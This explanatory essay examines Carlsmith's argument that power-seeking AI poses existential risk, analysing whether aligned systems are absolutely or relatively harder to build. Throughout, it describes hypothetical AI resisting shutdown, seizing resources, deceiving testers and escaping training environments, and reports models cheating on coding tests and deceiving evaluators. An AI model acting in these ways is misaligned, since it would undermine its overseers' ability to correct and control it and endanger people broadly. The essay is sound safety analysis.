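# Relative and absolute difficulty in arguments about AI alignment

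## The argument from power-seeking AI and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as their designers intend. Researchers who think that advanced AI could end in catastrophe usually argue partly from the claim that this problem is hard. That claim can mean that an aligned system takes a great deal of effort, insight or time to build, which is absolute difficulty. It can also mean that an aligned system is harder to build than some misaligned system that people would be tempted to use instead, which is relative difficulty. Safe aeroplanes, for example, may be extremely hard to design, but this only puts people in danger if they fly in unsafe ones instead, as they might if those were easier to make.

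An argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith depends on the relative claim. Thorstad (2026) treats Carlsmith's argument as a leading formulation of the position he challenges in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and now works at Anthropic on the "constitution" for its Claude models, according to Forethought's short profile, *Joe Carlsmith*. He wrote the argument earlier, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he had joined the Worldview Investigations team in 2019. The team's job was to examine and write down the beliefs that decided which causes the organisation favoured, above all its beliefs about AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the team wanted thoughtful outsiders to be able to follow its reasoning without trusting its staff, and then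 either accept it or say where it went wrong. Its model was the charity evaluator GiveWell, which publishes its cost-effectiveness analyses of things like anti-malarial bednets.

That ambition explains the form of the report that Carlsmith made public in April 2021 and posted as a preprint in 2022. It first argues that intelligent agency is a very powerful force, and that people who create agents much more intelligent than themselves are playing with fire, because agents with flawed objectives would often have reason to seek power over humans. It then gives a more specific argument with six premises, each assigned a probability, which together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. In a March 2022 talk on the report, Carlsmith explained existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and everything the human species might have done with it. Carlsmith later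 cut the text to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad co-edited.

### The six premises

The argument concerns only AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which Carlsmith abbreviates to APS.

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system. This definition deliberately requires less than "superintelligence" or "human-level AI", since a system that is superb at hacking and poor at everything else might still be dangerous.

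A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Self-driving cars probably do this, but thermostats do not. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and things. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, plans well but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

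Here are Carlsmith's premises in plain words. The percentage after each is the credence (subjective probability) he gave it in 2021.

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. (65 percent)
2. There are strong incentives to build them. (80 percent)
3. APS systems that would not seek power against their designers' intentions are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive enough for someone to deploy anyway. (40 percent)
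4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and do enormous damage, which Carlsmith pegs at more than $1 trillion in total. (65 percent)
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40 percent)
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. (95 percent)

Each credence is conditional on the premises above it, so Carlsmith's 40 percent on the third is his probability that aligned APS systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, given that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to. In an appendix he restates the argument in three steps, without the premise about incentives, and his credence in the difficulty premise falls to 35 percent. He explains that when incentives are weaker, a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying at all. The difficulty premise therefore depends on demand for these systems as well as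 on engineering.

The product of the six credences is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note doesn't include new figures for the separate premises, so the 40 percent figure for alignment difficulty reflects his view in 2021.

He argues for some of the other five numbers in much more depth than others. For feasibility he relies on his own forecast and his colleagues' investigations. One of these, a model by Ajeya Cotra that starts from the computing power of the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, gave a probability of more than 65 percent for transformative AI by 2070. He uses "incentives" in a wide sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make them is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables even though nobody asked for the flammability. In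 the same way, companies might end up with planning, strategically aware systems because current training methods produce them most cheaply. He gives this premise a 20 percent chance of being false, mostly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work instead.

The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, roughly what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, and he leaves a 35 percent chance that the premise is false, partly because governments and companies might respond to those accidents. He thinks going from trillion-dollar damage to the disempowerment of everyone is a very large step, so he gives the fifth premise only 40 percent. He admits he has not thought very much about the sixth. He also cautions that the premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market to settle, and that most of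 the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

Thorstad labels each premise, calling the third "Alignment Difficulty". He also states the premises without their conditions. This makes the argument easier to take in, but it obscures the dependence on incentives just described.

### Misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith uses "misaligned" narrowly, for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, the loss is unintended, but the fault lies in the system's competence, not its objectives. Misaligned behaviour is competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous way to decide whether a given failure comes from the objectives or from something else,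 and he expects the distinction to be unclear in some cases.

Much misaligned behaviour poses no threat to humanity's future. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send power only to town A during certain kinds of storm. This meets the definition of misalignment, and the people of town B may suffer badly. But the harm is limited because the AI does nothing to extend its control, and the engineers can correct it or switch it off once they notice the problem.

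The same system would be engaging in misaligned power-seeking if it broke into other computers to get more processing power for its calculations, or if it resisted when engineers tried to take away its control of the grid. Misaligned power-seeking means active efforts by an AI to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, arising from problems with its objectives. Carlsmith thinks this is the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. A system that seeks no power can do harm only with the power it already holds, and it will not resist losing that power when people move to stop it.

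The instrumental convergence hypothesis connects the first version of the grid to the second. It holds that power helps with almost any objective, so a strategically aware planner with a flawed objective will by default have some incentive to seek power. Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. A grid controller might plan cleverly to favour town A but never consider plans that involve grabbing resources, perhaps because its training punished every visible attempt. He finds this possible but delicate, since the system would have to keep overlooking something it is well placed to notice.

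Thorstad disputes this step. He argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, and that an agent that pursues some power need not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith had already drawn a different lesson from human behaviour. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The examples are compatible, because the robbery would harm other people and picking up the cheque would not. The two philosophers therefore disagree about how much weight a badly aligned system would give to the people in its way.

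Thorstad's evidence here is weaker than his logic. He argues that language models already grasp morality too well to make crude errors. He reports that he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. But Carlsmith expects an advanced system to understand what people want. His concern is the difficulty of making it pursue what they want, and a good answer in a conversation is weak evidence about that.

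The dispute affects the third premise, that alignment is difficult, as well as the fourth. Thorstad points out that defenders of the third premise also rely on instrumental convergence, because they say alignment is hard on the grounds that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help to achieve. If the tendency to seek power is weaker than they think, an AI that doesn't seek power is easier to build, and alignment is less difficult.

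### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith gives a strict standard and a looser one for how well a system must behave to count as aligned, and the choice between them changes how hard alignment looks.

Here, a system is fully aligned if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, so tampering with the system's internals does not count. Similarly, a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. A fully aligned system need not share all its designer's values. A cleaning robot, for example, needs no view on its owner's politics, and a system that shuts down or asks for guidance in unforeseen situations could qualify. The standard is still strict because it covers a vast range of circumstances that will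 never arise.

A system is practically aligned if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. (Carlsmith uses "PS-aligned" for both full and practical alignment, to mark that only power-seeking is at issue.) Full alignment implies practical alignment, but not the reverse. For example, a grid controller that would resist being switched off if it gained internet access, but never gains it, is practically aligned but not fully aligned.

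Designers can therefore improve the system's objectives, so that it behaves well on a wider set of inputs, and they can restrict the inputs it receives in use to those on which it behaves well. Employers routinely impose such restrictions. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who cares about his own money. The arrangement works because Bob gets paid, has no access to the company's bank account and would face trouble if he stole. It would stop working if Bob were a good enough hacker. Restrictions have to get stronger as the system becomes more capable, and Carlsmith regards a system that would seize power under some conditions as a warning sign about the whole project, even if those conditions never arise.

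He still ultimately cares about practical alignment, which is what the third premise is about. He expects full alignment of APS systems to be very difficult. He is much less sure about practical alignment, because it depends on how a system's abilities, objectives and circumstances combine, and his 40 percent probability for the premise reflects that doubt.

The premise also uses the word "harder", which implies a comparison by some measure. To judge Carlsmith's premise, a reader needs to know what he is comparing, how to measure the difference in difficulty, and how large that difference must be for catastrophe to follow. Evidence about the actual difference can't settle the question until these are clear.

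## Writing the comparison out in full

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith states the difficulty premise in at least five places, but he does not compare the same two things each time.

| Place in Carlsmith's text | The harder system to build | The easier system to build | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Aligned, powerful and agentic | Misaligned, powerful and agentic, but superficially attractive to deploy | Much harder |
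| Introduction | An APS system that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input it would meet if deployed | An APS system that would, but is superficially attractive | Much harder |
| Start of the section on deployment | Genuinely practically aligned | Practically misaligned, but able enough to be superficially attractive | Substantially easier |
| End of the section on deployment | Fully aligned | Less than fully aligned, but useful and apparently well-behaved in testing | Much easier |
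| Section on probabilities | Practically aligned if deployed | Practically misaligned if deployed, perhaps without the decision-makers knowing, but superficially attractive | Much harder |

Readers can't tell from the abstract how well the aligned system has to behave. In the introduction, at the start of the deployment section, and in the section on probabilities, Carlsmith means practical alignment, which covers only the inputs a system will receive. At the end of the deployment section, he switches to full alignment, which covers every physically possible input.

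He is much more confident that the gap is large when the standard is full alignment, especially if developers still use roughly today's machine learning methods, searching for systems that score well on measurable behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. His 40 percent figure is for the comparison that uses practical alignment.

The definitions guarantee that the difficulty gap for practical alignment is no bigger than the gap for full alignment. Let F and P be the difficulty of building the easiest fully aligned system and the easiest practically aligned system. Let f and p be the difficulty of building the easiest attractive system that is not fully aligned and the easiest attractive system that is not practically aligned. Every fully aligned system is also practically aligned, so P ≤ F. It follows that every practically misaligned system also falls short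 of full alignment, so p ≥ f. Therefore P − p ≤ F − f.

The gap could therefore be enormous for full alignment but close to zero for practical alignment, if developers could easily keep imperfect systems away from the inputs that trigger their bad behaviour. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that they can't, because the world may be changing fast, developers may not understand their systems, and the systems may have deceived them during training. A reader who agrees that full alignment is much harder must also accept this claim about inputs to accept the third premise.

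Carlsmith questions what the premise assumes about both the aligned and the misaligned system. The aligned one might not be that hard to build, since training strongly against visible power-seeking could achieve much of what is needed if developers keep realistic control over what the system can do and the situations it faces after deployment. The misaligned one might rarely look good enough to deploy. It could get deployed by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cares about being deployed, gains enough from it, and escapes detection by people looking for this behaviour.

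### What "superficially attractive" adds

The words "superficially attractive" determine how hard the easier system is to build, because without them any misaligned system would count, including one that nobody would want. Carlsmith gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If these robots can't be given the right objectives, he expects that developers will have trouble making a profitable one, not that lots of robots will go around killing people's cats.

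So the misaligned system must also behave well, up to a point. It has to understand what its users want, read their instructions charitably, ask when it is unsure and refrain from immediately hacking its own reward system. Carlsmith suggests that a shortage of something like alignment already limited the usefulness of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 seemed to contain a lot of basic medical knowledge, but users had trouble getting at it, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text rather than to be useful.

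The gap in cost between an aligned system and a misaligned one includes only the cost of alignment beyond what customers demand. One standard training method, for example, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that companies have commercial reasons to use it, because it makes models more helpful and reduces behaviour such as insults. A developer would pay for this training even when building the misaligned system, so its cost cancels out of the comparison.

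How well a system must behave to count as good enough depends on who is deciding. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a document about Carlsmith's argument, describes the easier system as one that seems useful and benign enough for some people to feel comfortable using it. This is narrower than Carlsmith's view, because he also expects some people to deploy systems that make them uncomfortable. He imagines scientists creating chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines in exchange for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of both. During a pandemic, even people who knew this would be under strong pressure to use the chimpanzees. The word "superficially" is therefore slightly misleading, since someone who knowingly takes a risk for a real vaccine has not been misled by appearances.

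The standard can also change while the technology stays the same. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. If AI developers expect losses like that, they will find a doubtful system less attractive. Better tests would have a similar effect, because they would expose more misaligned systems before deployment, and any they missed would have to be good enough to pass. In both cases the gap shrinks even though the aligned system is no easier to build. Competition has the opposite effect, since a developer who fears falling behind may accept a system it would otherwise reject.

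### What the two systems must have in common

Dung and Mai give an extreme example of what goes wrong when the two systems being compared differ in capability. AI systems at the level of 2010 cannot cause a catastrophe, so a policy of building only such systems would be safe. Dung and Mai reject it as a safety proposal because more capable systems are so beneficial that many developers would keep building them.

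Suppose someone nevertheless used a 2010 system as the aligned system in Carlsmith's comparison. It might be a spam filter, which seeks no power on any input and costs almost nothing to build. The misaligned system might be able to run a company's research, but would seek power in some of the situations it will meet. Alignment would then look like a solved problem because the spam filter is far easier to build, even though it is useless to a company that wants its research done.

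One way to repair the comparison is to require that the aligned system can run the research too, so that its cost becomes the cost of building a research system that doesn't seek power. The other is to keep the spam filter and add the value of the research that goes undone to its cost. Either repair correctly makes the aligned system expensive, but using both would count the same loss twice.

Carlsmith avoids the crude version of this mistake by requiring both systems to be APS systems. But "APS" only sets a minimum, so a system that barely beats the best human hackers qualifies, and so does one that beats the best humans at everything. If the aligned system is the first kind and the misaligned one is the second, the 2010 problem recurs on a smaller scale. To avoid this, the two systems need to be about equally good at the tasks their users care about.

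A more realistic case is Scientist AI, a design that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed. It would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, but would not act in the world to pursue goals. Dung and Mai argue that this would avoid several ways other safety methods could fail, such as a system pretending to be aligned. They also predict, without measuring the shortfall, that it will probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give decision-makers strong incentives to use something else.

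Scientist AI does no agentic planning, so it isn't an APS system and can't be the aligned system in Carlsmith's third premise. It bears on his second premise instead, because people would have less reason to build APS systems if it could do most of what they want from AI. Someone who offers it as proof that alignment is easy is making a claim about demand for APS systems, and should account for what users would lose by choosing Scientist AI.

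The comparison also needs to use the same date for both systems. Methods of controlling an AI's objectives improve over time, and Carlsmith asks whether people will have learned to align APS systems by the time they can build them. Suppose an attractive misaligned system becomes feasible in 2035, and an equally capable aligned one becomes feasible in 2040 at the same price. Comparing only the prices would miss that a developer in 2035 has to choose between deploying the misaligned system and waiting five years. Carlsmith gives one probability for the whole period to 2070, although the premise could be true when the first APS systems appear and false ten years later.

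The comparison should also keep the developer the same. A rich laboratory with good safety researchers might find an aligned system only slightly harder to build than a misaligned one, while a small rival might be unable to build an aligned system at all. Comparing the rich laboratory's aligned system with the small one's misaligned system would confuse the difficulty of alignment with differences in money and skill. Carlsmith expects more and more actors to become able to build APS systems unless someone works to prevent it, so there will be many gaps in difficulty, and a small gap at the leading laboratory is little evidence about the others.

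Developers also differ in their willingness to pay, which is separate from the size of the gap. Dung and Mai think that private laboratories are unlikely to bear the high cost of methods like Scientist AI, because they would risk falling behind, and that publicly funded projects might be better placed to do so. The two could differ in this way even if the method were equally expensive for both.

### Counting the cost of restrictions

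Practical alignment depends on how people use a system, so the same system can appear on either side of the comparison. The grid controller that would resist shutdown if it had internet access changes sides once its operators connect it, though building it takes the same effort either way. Carlsmith is therefore comparing one system under its conditions of use with another system under its own.

Developers can achieve practical alignment by limiting what a system can do. Carlsmith suggests that an APS system excellent at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Developers can also limit the system's circumstances, such as by cutting off its internet access or monitoring it so closely that it expects to be caught misbehaving.

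Some of these limits have almost no downside. A factory robot may do its job just as well without access to the outside world. But a personal assistant that can't use the internet would be much less useful, and a company that relies on specialised systems may have to replace its robots whenever it redesigns the factory. Giving systems only short-term objectives would weaken their reasons to seek power, but companies will also want AI for long-term work, such as running factories and managing long experiments. People can check each step a system takes, but the faster the system works, the more these checks slow it down.

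These difficulties also recur. Carlsmith warns that methods that rely on limiting capability may become obsolete, because there are strong incentives to make leading systems more capable. Monitoring and security have to keep pace too, so achieving practical alignment once with little difficulty does not show how difficult it will be for the next system.

Practical alignment can look easy if we ignore the restrictions used to achieve it. In the extreme case, an APS system that nobody ever switches on is practically aligned, because it receives no inputs on which to misbehave. Carlsmith excludes this case by asking how systems would behave if deployed, but a system deployed under crippling restrictions comes close to it.

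The comparison depends on which costs the developer counts. Suppose a developer can build an attractive system for $10 billion, but the system would seek power if released without restrictions. A fully aligned system with the same abilities would cost $30 billion. The developer could make the $10 billion system practically aligned by spending $1 billion on monitoring and giving up $2 billion of business that the restrictions rule out. Compared with releasing the system unrestricted, full alignment costs $20 billion more and practical alignment costs $3 billion more. If the developer counts only the cost of building the system, practical alignment appears to cost nothing extra.

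### A checklist for claims that alignment is hard

Anyone who wants to turn such a claim into a full comparison can ask these questions:

1. Does the aligned system have to behave well on every possible input, or only on those it will receive?
2. What would people use instead, and who would find it attractive enough to deploy?
3. Are the two systems equally good at the tasks their users care about? If not, has the claimant counted the shortfall as a cost?
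4. Which developer is building them, and when?
5. Under what conditions will people use each system, and what do any restrictions cost?
6. How much harder is the aligned system, and in what unit?

The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is a useful test case because its title states the claim in its simplest form. Its author thinks current models are fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. The essay borrows a graph from the AI researcher Chris Olah that shows different levels of alignment difficulty. At the easy end, developers only have to train away behavioural problems they can easily detect.

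In that easy world the gap would probably be small. Testers and customers would notice the same problems in the misaligned system, so its developer would have to fix most of them before many people wanted to use it. A large gap would have to come mostly from problems that testing doesn't reveal, or that some developers know about and tolerate. Written as a comparison, the worry is roughly that, in a given year, a leading developer would need some number of months longer to build a system that doesn't seek power on any input it will receive than to build one that is equally capable and passes the same tests but seeks power once deployed.

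## Deciding when relative difficulty matters and when absolute difficulty does

Carlsmith argues that aligned APS systems are harder to build than misaligned ones, not just that they are hard to build, because hard problems do not usually cause catastrophes by themselves. His reasons for making this comparison are mostly good, though the best known of them proves less than it appears to. In some situations, the absolute difficulty of alignment matters regardless of the size of the gap.

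### Why difficulty alone does not put people in danger

Aligned APS systems may well be difficult to build, but so is any APS system. Carlsmith therefore focuses on which research finishes first. Suppose that researchers start on both problems at once, and that alignment takes forty years while APS systems take fifty. Alignment is then extremely hard, but researchers solve it ten years before they need it. If alignment instead takes two years and APS systems take one, alignment is easy by the standards of large engineering projects, but for a year people can build APS systems without knowing how to align them.

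It is hard to guess which problem will be solved first, because progress on one affects the other. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), many of the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level, and researchers may be unable to make much progress on them without access to such systems. If so, part of the work on alignment can't begin until the dangerous systems nearly exist, so it is likely to finish late. Carlsmith suggests that people could align weaker systems and use them to devise methods for aligning stronger ones, but he warns that this might not work. The weaker systems may have no adequate plan either, and people might then build more and more capable helpers until they can no longer control them.

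People can also decline to use a technology that they can't make safe, as they would with unreliable planes. Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, and perhaps too safe, since slightly worse cars might already have been better than human drivers. Human drivers go on killing people while developers perfect the cars, but the difficulty of making the cars safe does not lead to many dangerous ones on the road.

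The premise requires a misaligned system that somebody wants to use anyway, because without one, the difficulty of alignment would delay advanced AI for a long time.

Abstention fails, however, if enough people deploy risky systems anyway, and each of them bears only part of the harm, much as each emitter of carbon dioxide does. Carlsmith points out that a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that governments took up the issue in the late 1960s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote. His more hopeful example is the pharmaceutical industry, where companies compete hard and gain from being first to market but have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market pressure set a minimum standard for all of them.

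Some AI companies say they would hold back. In an essay on its website, for example, OpenAI promises to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is some evidence that a leading company would consider holding back, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it needs to, and its promise does not bind its rivals.

Not deploying a system is also different from not building it. A company that recognises a dangerous system and keeps it in the laboratory avoids only some of the danger, because the system might still break out of its training environment and gain influence in the world. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment". It can happen even if nobody finds the system attractive to deploy, so his third premise does not cover it, and he says that his overall estimate is a lower bound partly for this reason.

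### The argument from an added property

Carlsmith has a general reason for expecting alignment to arrive late. It is usually easier to make a technology that does something than one that does it safely and reliably, because safety is an additional property that takes extra effort. A plane that flies at all is easier to build than one that flies safely in many conditions, an email client is easier than a secure one, and a nuclear chain reaction is easier than a safe reactor.

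He cites a 2015 TED talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published an extract in which Bostrom says that making superintelligent AI is a really hard challenge and that making it safe involves an additional challenge. The risk, he says, is that somebody works out how to build it before anybody has worked out how to make it safe. He was still fairly hopeful, because he thought the safety problems looked less difficult than superintelligence itself and that an AI could use its own intelligence to learn what people value. His worry applies even if safety is the smaller task, because someone could still build superintelligence without doing it.

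Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warned against assuming too early that one understands AI, and Carlsmith lists the chapter among his predecessors. The warning is about overconfidence, so it doesn't depend on comparing two systems. It helps explain how a developer could mistake a working system for a safe one.

The added-property argument does not establish Carlsmith's premise. Let u be the difficulty of building the easiest system that people would find useful enough to deploy, a the difficulty of building the easiest such system that is aligned, and m the difficulty of building the easiest such system that is misaligned. Every useful aligned system is a useful system, so the fact that alignment is an additional property implies only that u ≤ a. The premise requires m to be much smaller than a, which doesn't follow.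 Every useful system is either aligned or misaligned, so u is the smaller of a and m. If the easiest useful system is aligned, then u = a and m ≥ a.

Not being radioactive is an additional property for a table to have, but it takes no extra effort because the cheapest tables already have it. Fire resistance does take extra effort if the cheapest wood burns easily. The argument works only if avoiding power-seeking is more like fire resistance.

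Planes, email clients and reactors are evidence that safety often takes extra effort, and Carlsmith claims only that it generally does. But he chose these examples as illustrations, and they don't show how much extra effort safety takes, whereas the premise is that alignment is *much* harder. They also leave out the alignment work that customers demand anyway, as with house-cleaning robots.

To complete the argument, Carlsmith needs a reason to think that the easiest attractive system will be misaligned, and he offers some when he lists ways AI differs from other technologies. Engineers design bridges and rockets part by part, using physical principles that also help them predict failures. Developers of machine learning systems choose an architecture, a size and a training process, and get a system whose workings they mostly do not understand. Carlsmith observes that they can train bigger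 models, and plausibly sell them, without gaining that understanding. If safety requires understanding and usefulness doesn't, then the developer of the aligned system must do a lot of work that the other developer can skip. But he adds that it is an empirical question how much past engineers relied on understanding, and how much on trial and error, to make their technologies safe.

He also expects tests to be less reliable for AI than for planes, because a strategically aware system with bad objectives may have reason to behave well during tests. He cites a precedent from a simulation of evolution, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. Ofria programmed the system to test each mutant in an isolated environment and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating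 during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, and some still got through.

Ofria's organisms had no plans and no understanding of what he wanted, so they are poor evidence about deliberate deception. They do show that selecting for good test results can produce something that passes the test but lacks the property the test was supposed to measure. If that also happens with APS systems, the easiest system to build that passes may well be misaligned.

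In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith repeats a reply that he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car probably won't work, because its makers did not arrange the parts at random. Developers don't choose an AI's objectives at random either, so training might reliably find objectives that don't lead to power-seeking, even if most possible objectives would. Carlsmith calls this a "notably open empirical question".

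### Two kinds of doubt about the premise

Carlsmith uses the words "absolute" and "relative" himself when he explains why he gives the premise only 40 percent. Part of his doubt concerns the absolute difficulty of practical alignment, "granted that you can build APS systems at all". This excludes the work of building an APS system, so it is narrower than the total difficulty of building an aligned one. This part includes the possibility that training against visible power-seeking does much to achieve alignment. The rest of his doubt concerns how hard an aligned system is to build relative to a misaligned one that is still attractive to deploy, and it includes the possibility that tests and legal liability keep most misaligned systems off the market.

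Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the easiest APS system takes 100 units of effort, the easiest attractive misaligned one takes 130, and the easiest aligned one takes 150. The absolute difficulty of alignment, in Carlsmith's sense, is 50. The gap between the aligned and misaligned systems is only 20, because even the misaligned system takes 30 extra units to make useful and get through testing. An attractive misaligned system is itself an APS system, so it can't take less effort than the easiest one, and the gap can't be larger than the absolute difficulty in this sense. If alignment is easy, the gap must be small, but alignment can be very hard without the gap being large.

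Someone who accepts the premise must therefore believe both that alignment takes a lot of work beyond building an APS system and that a system can become attractive without most of that work. Carlsmith does not say how his 40 percent divides between these beliefs. A reader who is 80 percent sure that alignment is hard, and sees a 50 percent chance of a large gap if it is, arrives at 40 percent, as does a reader who reverses those numbers. But these readers should look for different evidence. One who mainly doubts that alignment is hard can learn most from research on training methods, while one who mainly doubts that misaligned systems will tempt anybody can learn more from the quality of tests, the damage accidents do and the strength of competition.

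### Scales of absolute difficulty

It may be impossible to align an APS system. The gap in difficulty between aligned and misaligned systems would then be infinite, and the premise would be true as long as somebody could build an attractive misaligned system. The comparison would correctly show the danger but would be a poor guide to what to do. A government that paid developers the extra cost of alignment would waste its money, because no amount would be enough. A developer that waited ten years for an aligned system would still have to choose between deploying a misaligned one and deploying nothing.

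Anthropic places the absolute difficulty of developing safe advanced AI on a spectrum "from very easy to impossible", which it divides into three scenarios.

- In the optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient. Anthropic names reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, its own method of training a model against a set of written principles. The main risks are then misuse and disruption such as widespread automation.
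- In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenarios, people essentially cannot control systems that are broadly more capable than themselves, and so must not develop or deploy very advanced ones.

The company has a different strategy for each. If the problem is intermediate, it will look for safe ways to train powerful systems. If the problem is unsolvable, it will collect evidence that safety methods fail and try to persuade the world to stop. In a nearly pessimistic case, it would consider putting all its effort into safety research while AI progress halts. Knowing the size of the gap wouldn't be enough to choose among these strategies, because a large gap could mean either that more research is needed or that research is hopeless.

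Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The text is dated March 2023 and was still on its website in July 2026, although people who work on alignment have given more recent opinions.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses a graph from Chris Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of famous problems. Alignment might be trivial, or as hard as building the steam engine, completing the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, an open question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level.

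His reason is that developers had so far met only easy versions of the hard problems. When he wrote, in late 2025, people could still understand what a model was doing by reading its output, and misaligned models tended to put their bad intentions in their written reasoning. He expected this to change as models became more capable. He worried most about training models heavily on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. At the start of 2024 he had given this a 20 to 25 percent chance of causing catastrophic misalignment, and in late 2025 he thought developers had still barely tested it. He had become less worried about training on text prediction alone, lowering his estimate from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent.

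Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he argued that the problem increasingly looks solvable, even though some early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The same article quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misalignment is "very elastic to how much people try" and estimates that international coordination and significant safety investment could bring it down to 7 percent.

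All these ratings are expert judgements, and the experts disagree about what future models will be like. The ratings are still useful for deciding how much effort to organise. A problem that resembles the Apollo programme probably needs a national budget, and one that resembles the steam engine may need only a few good laboratories. But a rating of "Apollo" doesn't show how hard it is to build the competing systems. Every attractive system might need almost as much work, or a careless rival might be able to build a tempting misaligned one with a small fraction of the effort.

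### Having to succeed at the first attempt

Engineers have usually made technologies safe by learning from failures. Carlsmith thinks there will be much less room for this with APS systems, because a system that seeks power may become harder to stop as it gains some. He compares it to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, whereas the harm from a plane crash is limited and does not spread. A building that stores a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should be able to survive a nuclear attack, though a bridge doesn't need to. He finds the human record with high-security biological laboratories, nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons far from comforting. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that recent models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs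 express the author's intuitions.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that developers must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a failure at that level would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it.

Suppose an alignment method works 80 percent of the time. If developers can survive and recognise their failures, they can try again until it works. That would take 1.25 attempts on average, so alignment would be easy. If the first failure is final, the same method has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone.

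In this example, a cautious developer who pays for every safety measure could still deploy a misaligned system by mistake, without being tempted by a cheaper one. We can fit the case into Carlsmith's comparison by counting the failed attempt as the attractive misaligned system, since it passed the tests and cost less than an aligned one would have. But being willing to pay more doesn't help the developer much unless they can tell that the attempt failed.

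Hubinger calls the resulting task "one-shotting alignment". Developers would need a training process they trust to produce an aligned system even when they can't check the result. He suggests in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the best evidence for such a process would come from first trying it on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

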